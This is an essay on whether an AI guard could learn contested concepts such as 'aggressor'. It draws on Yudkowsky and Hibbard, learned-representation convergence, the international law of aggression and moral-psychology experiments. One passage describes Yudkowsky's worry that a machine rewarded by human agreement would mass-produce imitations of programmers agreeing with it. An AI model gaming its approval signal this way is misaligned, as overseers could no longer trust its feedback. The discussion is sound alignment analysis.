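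Yudkowsky answered that being fooled was not the issue. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic set of training examples is compatible with an enormous number of these sortings. Some count a molecular smiley face as a smile and some don't, and which one a learner settles on depends on how it generalizes. We reject the molecular faces at once because we know what we wanted the machine for.

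Yudkowsky used the case of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether ending her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece lay breathing with most of the brain gone, so the considerations her case raises did not affect how anyone labeled the pictures. He wrote that they "cast no shadow on the training data".

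A guard that has learned people's entitlements well still faces the same problem. Suppose Cora openly builds a program that talks, jokes and gives advice exactly as Ada does, and first Ada's customers and then her friends switch to it. Nobody touches Ada, takes her property or lies to anyone. Cora would seem to be allowed to do this under rules about competition but not under rules about using another person's identity. People developed both sets of rules before anyone could be replaced in this way. Ada's town will presumably argue about it and reach a view, but the guard can't yet learn that view from any record.

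The guard could ask a human about doubtful cases. In *Unnatural Categories*, Yudkowsky considered the same idea for a paperclip-making machine that would check every doubtful object with its maker. He put "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'" in quotation marks, hinting that the machine would have to interpret each of them. In 2004, Hibbard made a similar proposal, that expressions of human agreement should reinforce a machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky expected such a machine to mass-produce things that, by its own standards, resembled programmers agreeing with it.

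The defense exception is safer than Hibbard's proposal in one respect. His machine would have been rewarded for producing as many smiles as possible, while the guard uses "attack" only as a condition for force, so it could decline to use force in any case too different from the ones it learned from. Yudkowsky accepted this sort of caution about borderline cases as a legitimate argument. But it would leave Ada less protected, because people who want to hurt her would look for unfamiliar ways to do it. The guard also needs a standard for "too different", and whether a new case counts as familiar can depend on the standard.

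A commenter on *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* argued that if someone keeps adding new examples on one side of a cluster, people have to debate whether the additions count, and some may want to redraw the concept around them and ignore some of the old examples. Cases of force, trade and speech change in this way all the time, because people keep inventing new ways to act toward one another.

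### Whether learners do converge

Since finite examples never determine a concept's boundary, much depends on whether different learners generalize alike. Wentworth and Lorell showed what follows if two agents' latents meet the conditions, but did not prove that learners do generalize alike. They gave only an intuitive argument for expecting natural latents in many minds, that a system with limited capacity will favor the smallest summary that still links its observations. Jenner and colleagues had objected in 2023 that no theorem showed that training or evolution selects for natural abstractions, and that nobody had run a major empirical test nearly two years after Wentworth announced his project. They also noted that the theory defined all the redundant information at once, without showing that it divides into separate concepts. For example, the speed and temperature of a gear are both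 redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two, which nobody uses as a concept. If "attack" is one of countless functions of redundant information, redundancy alone doesn't explain why the guard would pick it.

Some evidence supports the idea that different learners converge on the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things the words could refer to. Jenner and colleagues reported that image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. They also reported that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, developed concepts that human players use. In animals as different as fruit flies, pigeons and macaques, some neurons respond only to lines at a particular angle.

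As evidence of convergence among recent networks, Wentworth and Lorell cited a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and engineers' success in merging separately trained models. Huh and colleagues found that as image models and language models improve, they increasingly agree on which items resemble one another. But agreement between the two kinds of model reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that was strong.

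Other experiments count against it. Li and colleagues (2015) found that some features appeared in one network but not in others of the same design. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on an algebraic task and found that the networks differed in which representations they learned and in what order, even when the design and the order of the data were the same.

The result most relevant to a guard comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen, who in 2019 trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But on sentences that tested whether they could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. BERT is tiny by current standards, so we shouldn't expect a modern system to fail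 in the same way. Still, the result shows that models with the same design and training data can perform almost identically on familiar cases and differ widely in how well they distinguish who did what to whom.

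## Written definitions of aggression in international law

A designer who does not trust a machine to learn "aggressor" from examples could write a definition instead. Diplomats and lawyers have long tried to do this for states. The International Commission of Jurists (1973) traced the attempts back to a draft treaty of mutual assistance in 1923. The Brazilian jurist Gilberto Amado wrote in *Mémorandum présenté par M. Gilberto Amado* (1951) that the question of how to define aggression had replaced older speculation about which wars are just. The newer question may have seemed easier, since people who disagree about justice can still agree about which army crossed the border.

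### The list of 1933

Some early drafts defined aggression by a general formula. In 1924 the Greek diplomat Nikolaos Politis wrote that any state that resorts to force in violation of its treaty engagements is the aggressor, according to conference minutes reprinted in *Defining International Aggression*, a collection of the drafting documents. Anyone applying this formula must know what the state had promised, so the definition depends on entitlements.

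The Soviet Union proposed defining aggression by a list of acts. In July 1933 it signed the *Convention for the Definition of Aggression* with several neighbors, and the parties came to include Poland, Finland, Estonia and Latvia. They wanted to define aggression as specifically as possible, to remove any pretext for justifying it. Under Article II, the aggressor was the first state to commit any of five acts: declaring war on another state, invading it, attacking its territory, ships or aircraft, blockading its coasts, or supporting armed bands that had invaded it.

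The convention also ruled out political, military and economic excuses for aggression. An annex gave examples, including a revolution in the other country, a boycott and an unpaid debt. A similar rule for Ada's guard would protect Cora and Dev without anyone having to judge whether they had treated Ada fairly.

This definition is nearly factual. An observer with good evidence could apply most of the list, provided everyone agreed where the borders were. But the word "first" gives governments a reason to lie about the order of events. On November 26, 1939, the Soviet government announced that Finnish artillery had killed Soviet soldiers at the village of Mainila. Four days later it invaded Finland. Historians generally think that Soviet forces staged the shelling. The League of Nations was not persuaded and expelled the Soviet Union that December.

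The British foreign secretary Austen Chamberlain warned in 1927 that a definition of aggression would be "a trap for the innocent and a signpost for the guilty". A frightened government might commit a listed act in haste, and a careful aggressor could choose an act not on the list.

### The rapporteur who thought it could not be done

In 1950 the Soviet Union proposed a similar list to the UN General Assembly, which referred it to the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts. In his *Second report on a draft code of offences against the peace* (1951), the Commission's rapporteur on the subject, the Greek jurist Jean Spiropoulos, advised against defining aggression.

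Jean Spiropoulos thought that governments judging a real case relied on a "natural" notion of aggression rather than on legal constructions. This notion had an objective part, that a state had used violence first, and a subjective part, that the state had an aggressive intention. The kind and degree of violence required depended on the circumstances. He concluded that the notion could not be defined, and that no legal definition would cover every case because methods of aggression keep changing.

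Spiropoulos's view is compatible with a guard that learns the notion of aggression from cases, as he believed governments had. But "aggressive intention" repeats the word that needs defining. If it means an intention to seize territory, a causal model could represent it, although a country taking back its own land has that intention too. If it means an intention to do wrong, the definition depends on a view about what is wrong.

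Most members agreed with him that a list could never be complete, and feared that an incomplete one would restrict the UN's judgment. So they tried a general definition by the Panamanian jurist Ricardo Alfaro. The amended version defined aggression as the threat or use of force by one state against another for any purpose except self-defense or carrying out a UN decision or recommendation. Members had disagreed about including threats. Some thought a threat of force was only a threat of aggression, while others pointed out that governments had used such threats for aggressive ends.

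The Commission rejected the formula by seven votes to three, with one abstention. Some members thought it missed conceivable cases, and others thought it left out an essential element. Soon afterward the Commission included "any act of aggression" in a draft code of international crimes, with almost the same exceptions. A definition with an exception for self-defense can identify the aggressor only if we already know who is defending themselves.

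### Resolution 3314, article by article

The General Assembly needed four special committees to agree on a definition, which it adopted by consensus on December 14, 1974, as an annex to Resolution 3314. By then the negotiators had stopped trying to choose between a general formula and a list of acts. *A Proposed Definition of Aggression*, by Ferencz, reports that they all accepted a definition with both, plus a statement that the Security Council could add further acts.

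| Article | Content | What a person needs in order to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aggression is a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territory or independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter | Facts about the use of force, and a legal judgment about the Charter |
| 2 | Using force first, in contravention of the Charter, is prima facie evidence of aggression, but the Security Council may find otherwise | Facts about who acted first, a legal judgment, and the Council's view of the circumstances |
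| 3 | Lists acts such as invasion, bombardment, blockade, attacks on forces or fleets, and sending armed bands | Mostly facts |
| 4 | The list is not exhaustive, and the Council may add to it | The Council's judgment |
| 5 | No political, economic or military consideration justifies aggression | Nothing more, once somebody has established aggression |
| 6 | The definition does not change the Charter's rules on lawful force | A legal judgment about self-defense |
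| 7 | The definition does not prejudice the right of peoples under colonial, racist or alien rule to struggle for self-determination and receive support | A judgment about which peoples qualify and what support they may receive |

Prima facie evidence is enough to establish a point unless somebody rebuts it. Article 2 therefore turns the 1933 rule about who acted first into a presumption, which the Council may set aside if, for example, the acts were not grave enough. The presumption covers only force that contravenes the Charter, a legal condition that footage of a state firing first could not establish.

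A note to Article 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* states that the word "State" is used without prejudice to questions of recognition. The definition therefore does not settle whether China would commit aggression by sending forces to Taiwan, because governments disagree about whether Taiwan is another state.

Even Article 3, the most factual part, raised disputes about entitlements. *Definition of Aggression*, Wilmshurst's 2008 introduction for the UN, describes several. Landlocked countries wanted "blockade" to include cutting off their access to the sea, but the negotiators only recorded in a report that the definition did not justify this. Coastal countries worried that protecting their fish stocks might count as attacking another state's fleet, so the negotiators added a note preserving each state's rights within its national jurisdiction. A patrol boat that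 fires on a trawler may therefore be enforcing the law or attacking a fleet, depending on whose waters they are in, and Finn and Ada's strip of land raises the same question.

The clause on armed bands was among the hardest to agree on. Earlier drafts covered organizing and supporting them, but the negotiators narrowed the text to sending them. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice accepted this clause as customary law. It held that sending armed bands could amount to an armed attack, but that supplying rebels with weapons did not.

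Article 7 reflects the colonial wars of the time. Two governments might give the same help to rebels in a neighboring country, and one could claim to be supporting a people's struggle for freedom. The article does not specify whether "support" includes weapons, and governments have disagreed about whether it does.

### The "manifest violation" test

Resolution 3314 was meant to guide the Security Council's judgments about states. At a conference in Kampala in 2010, members of the International Criminal Court agreed on a definition for trying individuals. Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, repeats the resolution's 1974 list of acts of aggression. It limits the crime to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action, and to an act that "by its character, gravity and scale" constitutes a manifest violation of the UN Charter. ICIP, a Catalan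 peace institute, recorded that lawyers had debated before the conference whether only the gravest uses of force should count.

Scale is largely factual, since investigators can count troops and casualties, but character is harder to assess. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop abuses in Kosovo, without the Security Council's permission. An independent commission called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Whether a similar campaign would be a manifest violation may depend on whether judges think its purpose matters, which raises again the question of what makes a war just.

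The International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes, a guide to what prosecutors must prove, separates facts from evaluation unusually clearly. Prosecutors must show that a leader knew the facts that made the violation manifest, but not that the leader made any legal assessment of them. The judges make that assessment. A designer could copy this by having the guard report what happened and a court decide the label, but the ruling would come too late to stop Ben from leaving with the money.

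### How governments have used the definition

According to Wilmshurst, the Security Council has scarcely ever used Resolution 3314 for its original purpose. One reason is that the Council can act without finding that aggression has occurred. The Charter gives it the same powers in response to any "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council called the invasion a breach of the peace and later authorized a war to reverse it.

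The five permanent members can also veto any finding against themselves. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft that deplored its aggression. The matter then went to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. On March 2 the Assembly cited the 1974 definition and deplored Russia's aggression by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

This is good evidence that governments with very different values can recognize a clear case, but governments also vote to please allies and suppliers. On February 24, 2025, a resolution that criticized Russia's continuing invasion passed by only 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. The same day, the Security Council adopted an American text that called for a swift end to the conflict and did not name an aggressor. The totals are not directly comparable because the texts differed,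 but the facts about who crossed the border in 2022 had not changed. A guard that learned the meaning of "aggressor" from official votes would partly learn which governments were allied.

### Force before an attack

Vladimir Putin claimed self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter when he announced Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". *Where There Are Good Arms There Must Be Good Laws* (Schildkraut, 2007) describes four schools of thought about whether the article lets a state strike first.

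Strict constructionists hold that a state must wait for an armed attack, because observers can verify an attack objectively. They cite a 1945 discussion within the American delegation that helped write the UN Charter. One delegate asked what the United States could do if a hostile fleet had set out toward an American republic but had not yet attacked. Harold Stassen, a senior delegate, answered that the United States could not attack the fleet but could send its own and be ready.

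A second school accepts force against an imminent attack. Its members argue that the Charter could hardly preserve an inherent right while removing part of it. They also point to the French text, which applies when a state "is the object of" an armed attack and may be less restrictive than the English. Their standard comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state later wrote that such force was justified only if the need for self-defense left no time for deliberation.

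Others think the size of the danger matters more than its timing, especially with weapons of mass destruction. Before invading Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush argued that Iraq's power to do harm would be many times greater in one or five years. The remaining school regards Article 51 as dead because states have violated it so often.

The strict school worries that any looser rule would let aggressors claim self-defense, as Nazi Germany did when it attacked Norway, Denmark and the Soviet Union. But a strict rule can require a country to accept a first attack that destroys its ability to resist.

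In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed senior commanders. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year or even a few months. Iran called the attack aggression and claimed its own right of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Some defenders of the strikes argued that the two countries were already at war, in which case who attacked first depends on when the war is taken to have begun.

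Ada's guard also needs a rule for this. It could estimate how likely Ben is to attack, but how likely an attack must be before the guard breaks Ben's wrist depends on how much the wrist matters compared with Ada's safety.

### How political scientists record who started it

Political scientists' most widely used data on such disputes come from the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014. The dataset records which state took the first militarized action and, separately, which states were revisionist, meaning they wanted to change the status quo. A state that acts first to prevent a change need not be revisionist.

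The state that strikes first may not be the one that first changed the status quo. Israel struck Egypt first in June 1967, but Egypt had changed the status quo two weeks earlier by announcing that it was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. If the closure was a blockade, Egypt was also the first to commit an act listed in the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression.

*First Use of Violent Force in Militarized Interstate Disputes, 1980-2001* (Caprioli and Trumbore, 2006) identifies which state first used violence, rather than only threatening or displaying force, in each violent dispute. States that used violence first were much more likely to be revisionist. This is a correlation, so some defenders may have struck first and some revisionists may have waited. *Aggression* (Dinstein, 2012) defines the legal concept to cover conduct that drives the victim to war as well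 as conduct that starts one, so it includes some states that did not strike first.

Even the order of events is hard to record. Gibler and Miller's *The Militarized Interstate Participant (MIP) Codebook* (2023) describes a rival dataset they produced after years of disagreement with the project. They kept a variable for the side that acted first but dropped the ones for revisionist aims, which their initial reviews suggested were not reliably coded. An earlier version of their corrections, made with Erin Little, changed more than 72% of the original data and recommended removing 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total, including 19 for which they could find no source. Their dataset competes with the project's, but they also cite the project's own estimates, which imply at least 2,588 errors in its dispute records.

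*The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023) explains how to record an event when nobody knows who fired first. Coders call it a "clash" and list the country with the lower identification number as the first mover. In a clash between India (750) and Pakistan (770), India would be listed first. The guide warns that users can read too much into such entries. It describes two nearly identical ambushes in which the victim fights back. Coders record a militarized act by one side if they know who started the fighting, and by both sides if they don't.

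Brown (2019), in *Measuring first use of force*, observed that political scientists' datasets did not measure whether a state had violated the Charter's ban on force. He derived such a measure from the dispute records, using several thresholds for how severe the force had to be. Autocracy, proximity and recent conflict were most consistently related to violations. A guard using this measure would have to choose one threshold before acting, whereas a researcher can report results for all of them.

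## Experiments on how people identify threats and aggressors

Political scientists can read the same records and still disagree about which state started a fight. A scuffle between two people seems easier to judge, and a designer might base the guard's concept of "aggressor" on what nearly everyone sees in such a scuffle. Psychologists have found some evidence of this shared core in very fast judgments, in apes and, less reliably, in babies. They have also found that people with different values judge threats, intentions and force differently when looking at the same events.

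### Who acts on whom

*Thematic roles* describes an experiment in which Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell showed English-speaking adults scenes such as a girl pushing a boy. Each scene appeared for only 37 or 73 milliseconds, too briefly for viewers to move their eyes. The researchers asked questions such as whether the boy was performing the action, and viewers answered better than chance even at the shorter time. *The Agent Preference in Visual Event Apprehension* reports that they could also recognize the kind of event.

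The viewers might have recognized only a pusher and the pusher's target, without any general idea of one person acting on another. *Thematic roles* treats their speed as a sign that they did use the general idea. Apes may share this idea. *Humans and great apes visually track event roles in similar ways* reports that adult humans and great apes watching short videos both switched their gaze between the one acting and the one acted on. This gives modest support to Wentworth's expectation that different learners arrive at the same abstractions, since apes have no courts or property law. But apes are our close relatives, and a machine might be much less like us.

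The ability is also only a small part of what the guard needs, because it would not distinguish the robber from the surgeon, or either of them from the guard when it twists Ben's wrist.

### Which side babies take

Recognizing that one person pushed another is different from siding with the victim. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies take sides before they can talk. Babies watched a character with large eyes try and fail to climb a steep hill. A "helper" bumped the climber up the hill, and a "hinderer" bumped it back down. When the researchers offered the babies the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

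Critics replied that the babies might simply like any character they associated with the climber's bouncing. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) compared the effects of bouncing and social cues, and concluded that the preference for helpers depended on whether the climber was looking toward its goal. If so, the babies were responding to what the climber was trying to do.

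Other laboratories had trouble repeating the result. In a related study from 2011, nine-month-olds watched a puppet try to open a box, and 75% of them chose the puppet that had helped it. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to repeat that study, each by a different group of experimenters. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill study with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

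The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeat well-known infant experiments together. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and got usable results from 567. Lucca (2024) reported that 49.34% of the infants who saw the climber preferred the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The preference for helpers may be weaker than Hamlin and her colleagues thought, may appear later in life, or may not exist.

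The question is not quite settled, because the ManyBabies result covers only one scenario (the hill) and one measure of preference (a single reach). *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that 11-month-olds looked more at a character that had helped someone with a ball. It suggests that the ball scenario may produce a larger effect than the hill scenario, and that looking may be a less noisy measure than a single reach.

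Some infant studies are closer to Ada's situation. In *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants* (2013), Kanakogi, Okumura and colleagues showed 10-month-olds an aggressive encounter, and the infants preferred the victim to the aggressor. When the researchers added a neutral object, the infants preferred the victim to the neutral object and avoided the aggressor.

A 2017 study by Kanakogi and others, described in *Is Defensive Behavior a Subtype of Prosocial Behaviors?*, added a protector. One character hit another hard, and a third, which had been watching from an enclosure, either moved between them or did not. Six-month-olds preferred the character that intervened. Further experiments suggested that they understood this character as wanting to protect the victim, but only 10-month-olds considered its intentions when approving of it. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent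 social interactions* builds on these findings, using the same kind of event to study what infants expect of each character.

If these results hold up, babies distinguish an attacker from a protector even though both interfere with somebody. Physical contact alone would not be enough to tell them apart, so even this early judgment would take account of what the characters want. But the infants saw only unprovoked blows, not conflicts like a dispute over land. Most such findings also come from single laboratories that tested small groups of babies. Because the hill study failed to replicate, it would be unwise to rely much on these findings until they have been repeated on a large scale.

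### Values and what people see

Adults agree about who hit whom in a simple picture, but a longer event leaves more room for disagreement. After a rough football game between Dartmouth and Princeton in 1951, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril asked students at both colleges which team had started the rough play. Of the Princeton students, 86% blamed Dartmouth. Among Dartmouth students, 36% blamed their own team and 53% blamed both. When the researchers showed students a film of the game, Princeton students noted an average of 9.8 violations by Dartmouth, and Dartmouth students noted 4.3.

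An American court case let researchers study the same thing with police use of force. A driver named Victor Harris fled when police tried to stop him for speeding, and after a chase of eight or nine miles Officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed his car. The crash left Harris permanently paralyzed from the neck down. In Scott v. Harris (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Scott. It relied on video from the police cars and held that no reasonable juror who saw it could deny that Harris had endangered other people's lives.

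Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans, drawn at random from a varied panel of 40,000. About three quarters agreed with the Court that Harris was more at fault than the police, and about as many agreed that the danger he posed justified ramming him. But 45% thought the chase had not been worth the risk to the public, and the answers depended heavily on the viewers' values. The researchers had predicted that people who favor hierarchy and self-reliance would mostly side with the police, and that those who favor equality and shared responsibility would be more critical.

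This experiment is only partly about how people perceive facts. The researchers asked viewers whether Harris had put the public at great risk of death, which is close to a factual question, but also who was at fault and whether the force was justified. The answers were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them into one score. Viewers may therefore have judged the danger first and then the force, or taken a side first and then seen a level of danger that fit it.

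In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed about 200 Americans the same video of a political demonstration and varied only what the viewers believed about it. The viewers played jurors in a lawsuit over the police's decision to break up the demonstration. Half believed the demonstrators were protesting abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed they were outside a military recruitment center, protesting "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from serving. The viewers then answered questions about what the protesters had done, including whether they had blocked pedestrians.

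| Viewers' outlook | Saw blocking at the abortion clinic | Saw blocking at the recruitment center |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical and communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 56% | 35% |
| Egalitarian and individualist | 76% | 45% |

Each cell had only about 25 people, so one person's answer moves a percentage by about four points and the figures are rough. But the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. Both hierarchical groups saw more blocking at the recruitment center, and both egalitarian groups saw more at the clinic. Everyone watched the same video, so the difference had to come from the viewers. They also disagreed about whether the protesters had threatened pedestrians or screamed in their faces.

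A rule that lets the guard remove people who block the door of Ada's shop will sound factual. But if Dev pickets the shop, this evidence suggests that people who dislike his cause will be more likely to say he is blocking the door.

### When threats become rare

People's standards can also change without any difference in politics. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) noted in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that concepts expand over time. Webster's dictionary defined aggression in 1960 as "an unprovoked attack or invasion", while some people now apply the word to making too little eye contact or asking someone where they are from. The researchers asked whether a concept might expand because clear examples of it become rare.

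In one experiment, 48 Harvard students judged 800 computer-generated faces as "threat" or "no threat". The researchers made the faces by blending the most and least threatening ones from an earlier set into a 60-step series. For half of the students, faces from the threatening half of the series appeared 50% of the time throughout. For the others, the share fell in stages from 50% to 6%, and these students began to judge faces as threats that they would earlier have judged harmless. The first group's judgments stayed the same.

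In a different experiment, 84 students reviewed proposals for scientific studies and rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical proposals became rare. The most thorough tests used colored dots. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue, even when the researchers told them to be consistent and offered them money for it. Nobody tested whether similar instructions or payments would affect how people judged the faces.

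One explanation, range–frequency theory, is that people judge each item partly by its rank among those they have seen recently. Suppose faces have threat scores from 0 to 100, spread evenly within each half of the scale. When half of the faces shown come from the upper half of the scale, a face with a score of 48 is more threatening than 0.5 × 0.96 = 48% of them. When only 6% come from the upper half, the same face is more threatening than 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 90% of them.

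Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) describes a study that supports this theory, in which Levari reduced or eliminated the effect by widening the range of the rare category, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. But the effect seems to occur when people judge the size of women's bodies and not men's, which ranking alone would not explain. Albrecht and Spektor think stereotypes learned from the media might play a part.

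The effect can also run the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) noted that people searching images for a target usually miss it more often when it is rarer. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* reports two experiments in which people also missed threatening targets more often when they were rarer.

Feedback may explain the difference. The students who judged faces never learned whether a face belonged to a dangerous person, and there was no such fact to learn. People who search for a hidden object can learn whether it was there, and they will be right more often if they expect common things. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network with correct answers, drawing the later training examples mostly from one category. The network identified 100% of the common items but only 61% of the rare ones, the opposite of what happened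 with the faces.

In a safe town, people who rate passersby without ever learning what became of them may gradually lower their standard for "threat", while people who search crowds for hidden knives may miss more of the knives. As Ada's street became safer, the first group would label more innocent customers as threats. A guard that learned from either group would learn the same shift in judgment.

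### Intention, allowing and being forced

Values also affect ordinary judgments about what someone caused, what he intended, and whether anyone forced him. Causal models seemed to make these ideas precise, but a designer who relied on them instead of words such as "threat" might not avoid the influence of values.

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story in which a vice president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit, and the program harms the environment. Of the people who read this story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The other participants read the same story with "harm" changed to "help", and 77% of them said the chairman did *not* help the environment intentionally.

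This result, known as the Knobe effect, is one of the most reliable in the field. In 2018, a project called Many Labs 2 repeated the experiment with almost 8,000 people in many countries. On a scale of intentionality from 1 to 7, participants rated the harm 5.34 on average and the help 2.17, a larger difference than in the original study.

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the chairman intended neither the harm nor the help, because he would have started the program even if the environment had been certain to change in the same way without it. The man who burned his neighbor's car along with his own garage also did not intend to destroy the car under this definition, though most people would probably say he destroyed it intentionally. This difference may arise partly because doing something intentionally is not quite the same as intending it. But a guard that learned from people's statements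 about who did what intentionally would learn the broader concept, which depends on whether the side effect was bad.

Fiery Cushman, Knobe and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found a similar effect in 2008 on how people distinguish doing from allowing. In one of their stories, a doctor disconnects a dying homeless man from a respirator, and the man dies. The doctor does the same thing in two versions of the story, but in one he thinks the patient deserves to die with dignity, and in the other he thinks the man is a bum who is wasting his time. People were more likely to say that the doctor ended the man's life, and less likely to say that he allowed it to end, when his motive was contemptible.

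The doctor's case matters for Dalrymple's ruling that withholding a cure does not pierce anyone's boundary. That ruling depends on a distinction between acting and failing to act, and people draw that distinction differently depending on their opinion of the person they are judging.

Judgments about whether someone was forced to act are especially relevant to coercion. In experiments that Jonathan Phillips and others published from 2009 on, a ship's captain in a storm must lighten his ship or it will sink. People tend to agree that the storm forced him to throw his wife's expensive cargo overboard. They are much less willing to agree that it forced him to throw his wife overboard, although the storm and the danger of sinking are the same. People seem to count someone as forced only if he could not reasonably have chosen any alternative, and they apparently think the captain could reasonably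 have gone down with the ship rather than kill his wife. This resembles the use of a moral baseline in theories of coercion.

Judgments of causation show the same pattern. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, people read about a man who had an accident while speeding home. They rated him as more of a cause of the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them.

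### Whether values distort the concept or belong to it

One can accept all of these results and still think that "threat", "intentionally" and "blocked" are neutral concepts that people apply badly. Football fans often misjudge fouls in their own team's favor, but "foul" means the same thing for both teams. *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* draws on two theories that could explain such errors. According to Alicke's culpable control model, people who want to blame someone interpret the facts in ways that support the blame. According to the theory of identity-protective cognition, people favor beliefs that are common in their own group because they stand to lose by disagreeing with friends and neighbors. If these theories are right, a designer could keep the neutral concept and look for ways to correct the errors people make in applying it.

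This reply is convincing for the protest. Hardly anyone would say, on reflection, that a demonstration's cause determines whether the demonstrators are standing in a doorway. The judgments about faces and dots look like errors too. Payment did not stop people from calling purple dots blue, but a mistake can be very persistent, just as people still see optical illusions after learning how they work.

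The reply is weaker for causation. In 2009 Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. By design, only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery. One day both touch it, and the machine short-circuits. People mostly said that the red wire caused the short circuit, although both wires were necessary. People have no wish to blame a wire, so such a wish cannot explain this answer. A better explanation is that people pick as the cause whatever departed from how things were supposed to go. If so, the concept of a cause depends on a standard of what is normal or proper, much as Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm depends on a default.

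For intention, the evidence is mixed. In 2006 Liane Young and colleagues gave Knobe's stories to a small group of people with damage to a part of the brain needed for normal emotional responses. These people showed the same asymmetry, so the effect is probably not just a burst of anger at the chairman. But in 2011 Ángel Pinillos and colleagues reported that people who judged the case in conditions that made careful thought easier gave answers closer to those of philosophers, many of whom deny that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. If the effect shrinks as people think harder, at least part of it is probably a mistake.

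Phillips, Knobe and Jamie Luguri proposed in 2015 that one process explains the results on intention, causation, allowing and force. To judge whether the storm forced the captain, people compare what he did with what else he could have done, and their moral views affect which alternatives seem relevant. The researchers found that drawing attention to particular alternatives, without changing the morality of the act, also changed people's judgments. On this account, the concept needs a comparison that values affect, so a designer who removed the values would need another way to choose the alternatives.

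To tell whether a judgment is distorted or the concept itself depends on values, an experimenter needs to know whether people endorse an influence on their judgment once they notice it. In the example of the push on the strip of land, the experimenter could show everyone the same video of Finn pushing Ada, tell half of the viewers that Finn owns the strip and the other half that Ada does, and ask who the aggressor was. If the two groups answered differently, the experimenter would tell each viewer about the other version and ask whether ownership should have mattered. Viewers should also be asked separately how much they disapprove of Finn, so that they don't use the word "aggressor" just to express disapproval.

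If most viewers said that ownership should not have mattered and changed their answers until they agreed, that would be evidence that the concept is neutral and that people had misapplied it. If they defended letting ownership affect their answers, ownership would be part of the concept, and any remaining disagreement should match disagreement about who has a right to the land. People can talk themselves into defending an error, so a careful experimenter would also check whether they still defended their answers after more time, more information and arguments from the other side.

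The same test could give different answers for different words, even about the same event. Someone who opposes abortion might admit that the demonstrators outside the clinic were blocking the door but deny that they were the aggressors, because she thinks they were protecting unborn children from being killed. A designer who hires people to label videos could hide the protesters' signs, and would probably get more consistent labels for "blocked". But if the labelers had to decide whether a push made someone an aggressor, hiding what the protest was about would remove a fact that many of them would want to know first.

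## What classifiers and language models do with these concepts

Researchers building filters for online comments paid people to label attacks years before language models could do it, and they measured how well the labelers agreed. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) paid at least ten people per comment to judge whether 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. They tried several versions of the question, kept the one that produced the most agreement, and dropped workers who did badly on test questions. Agreement still reached only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

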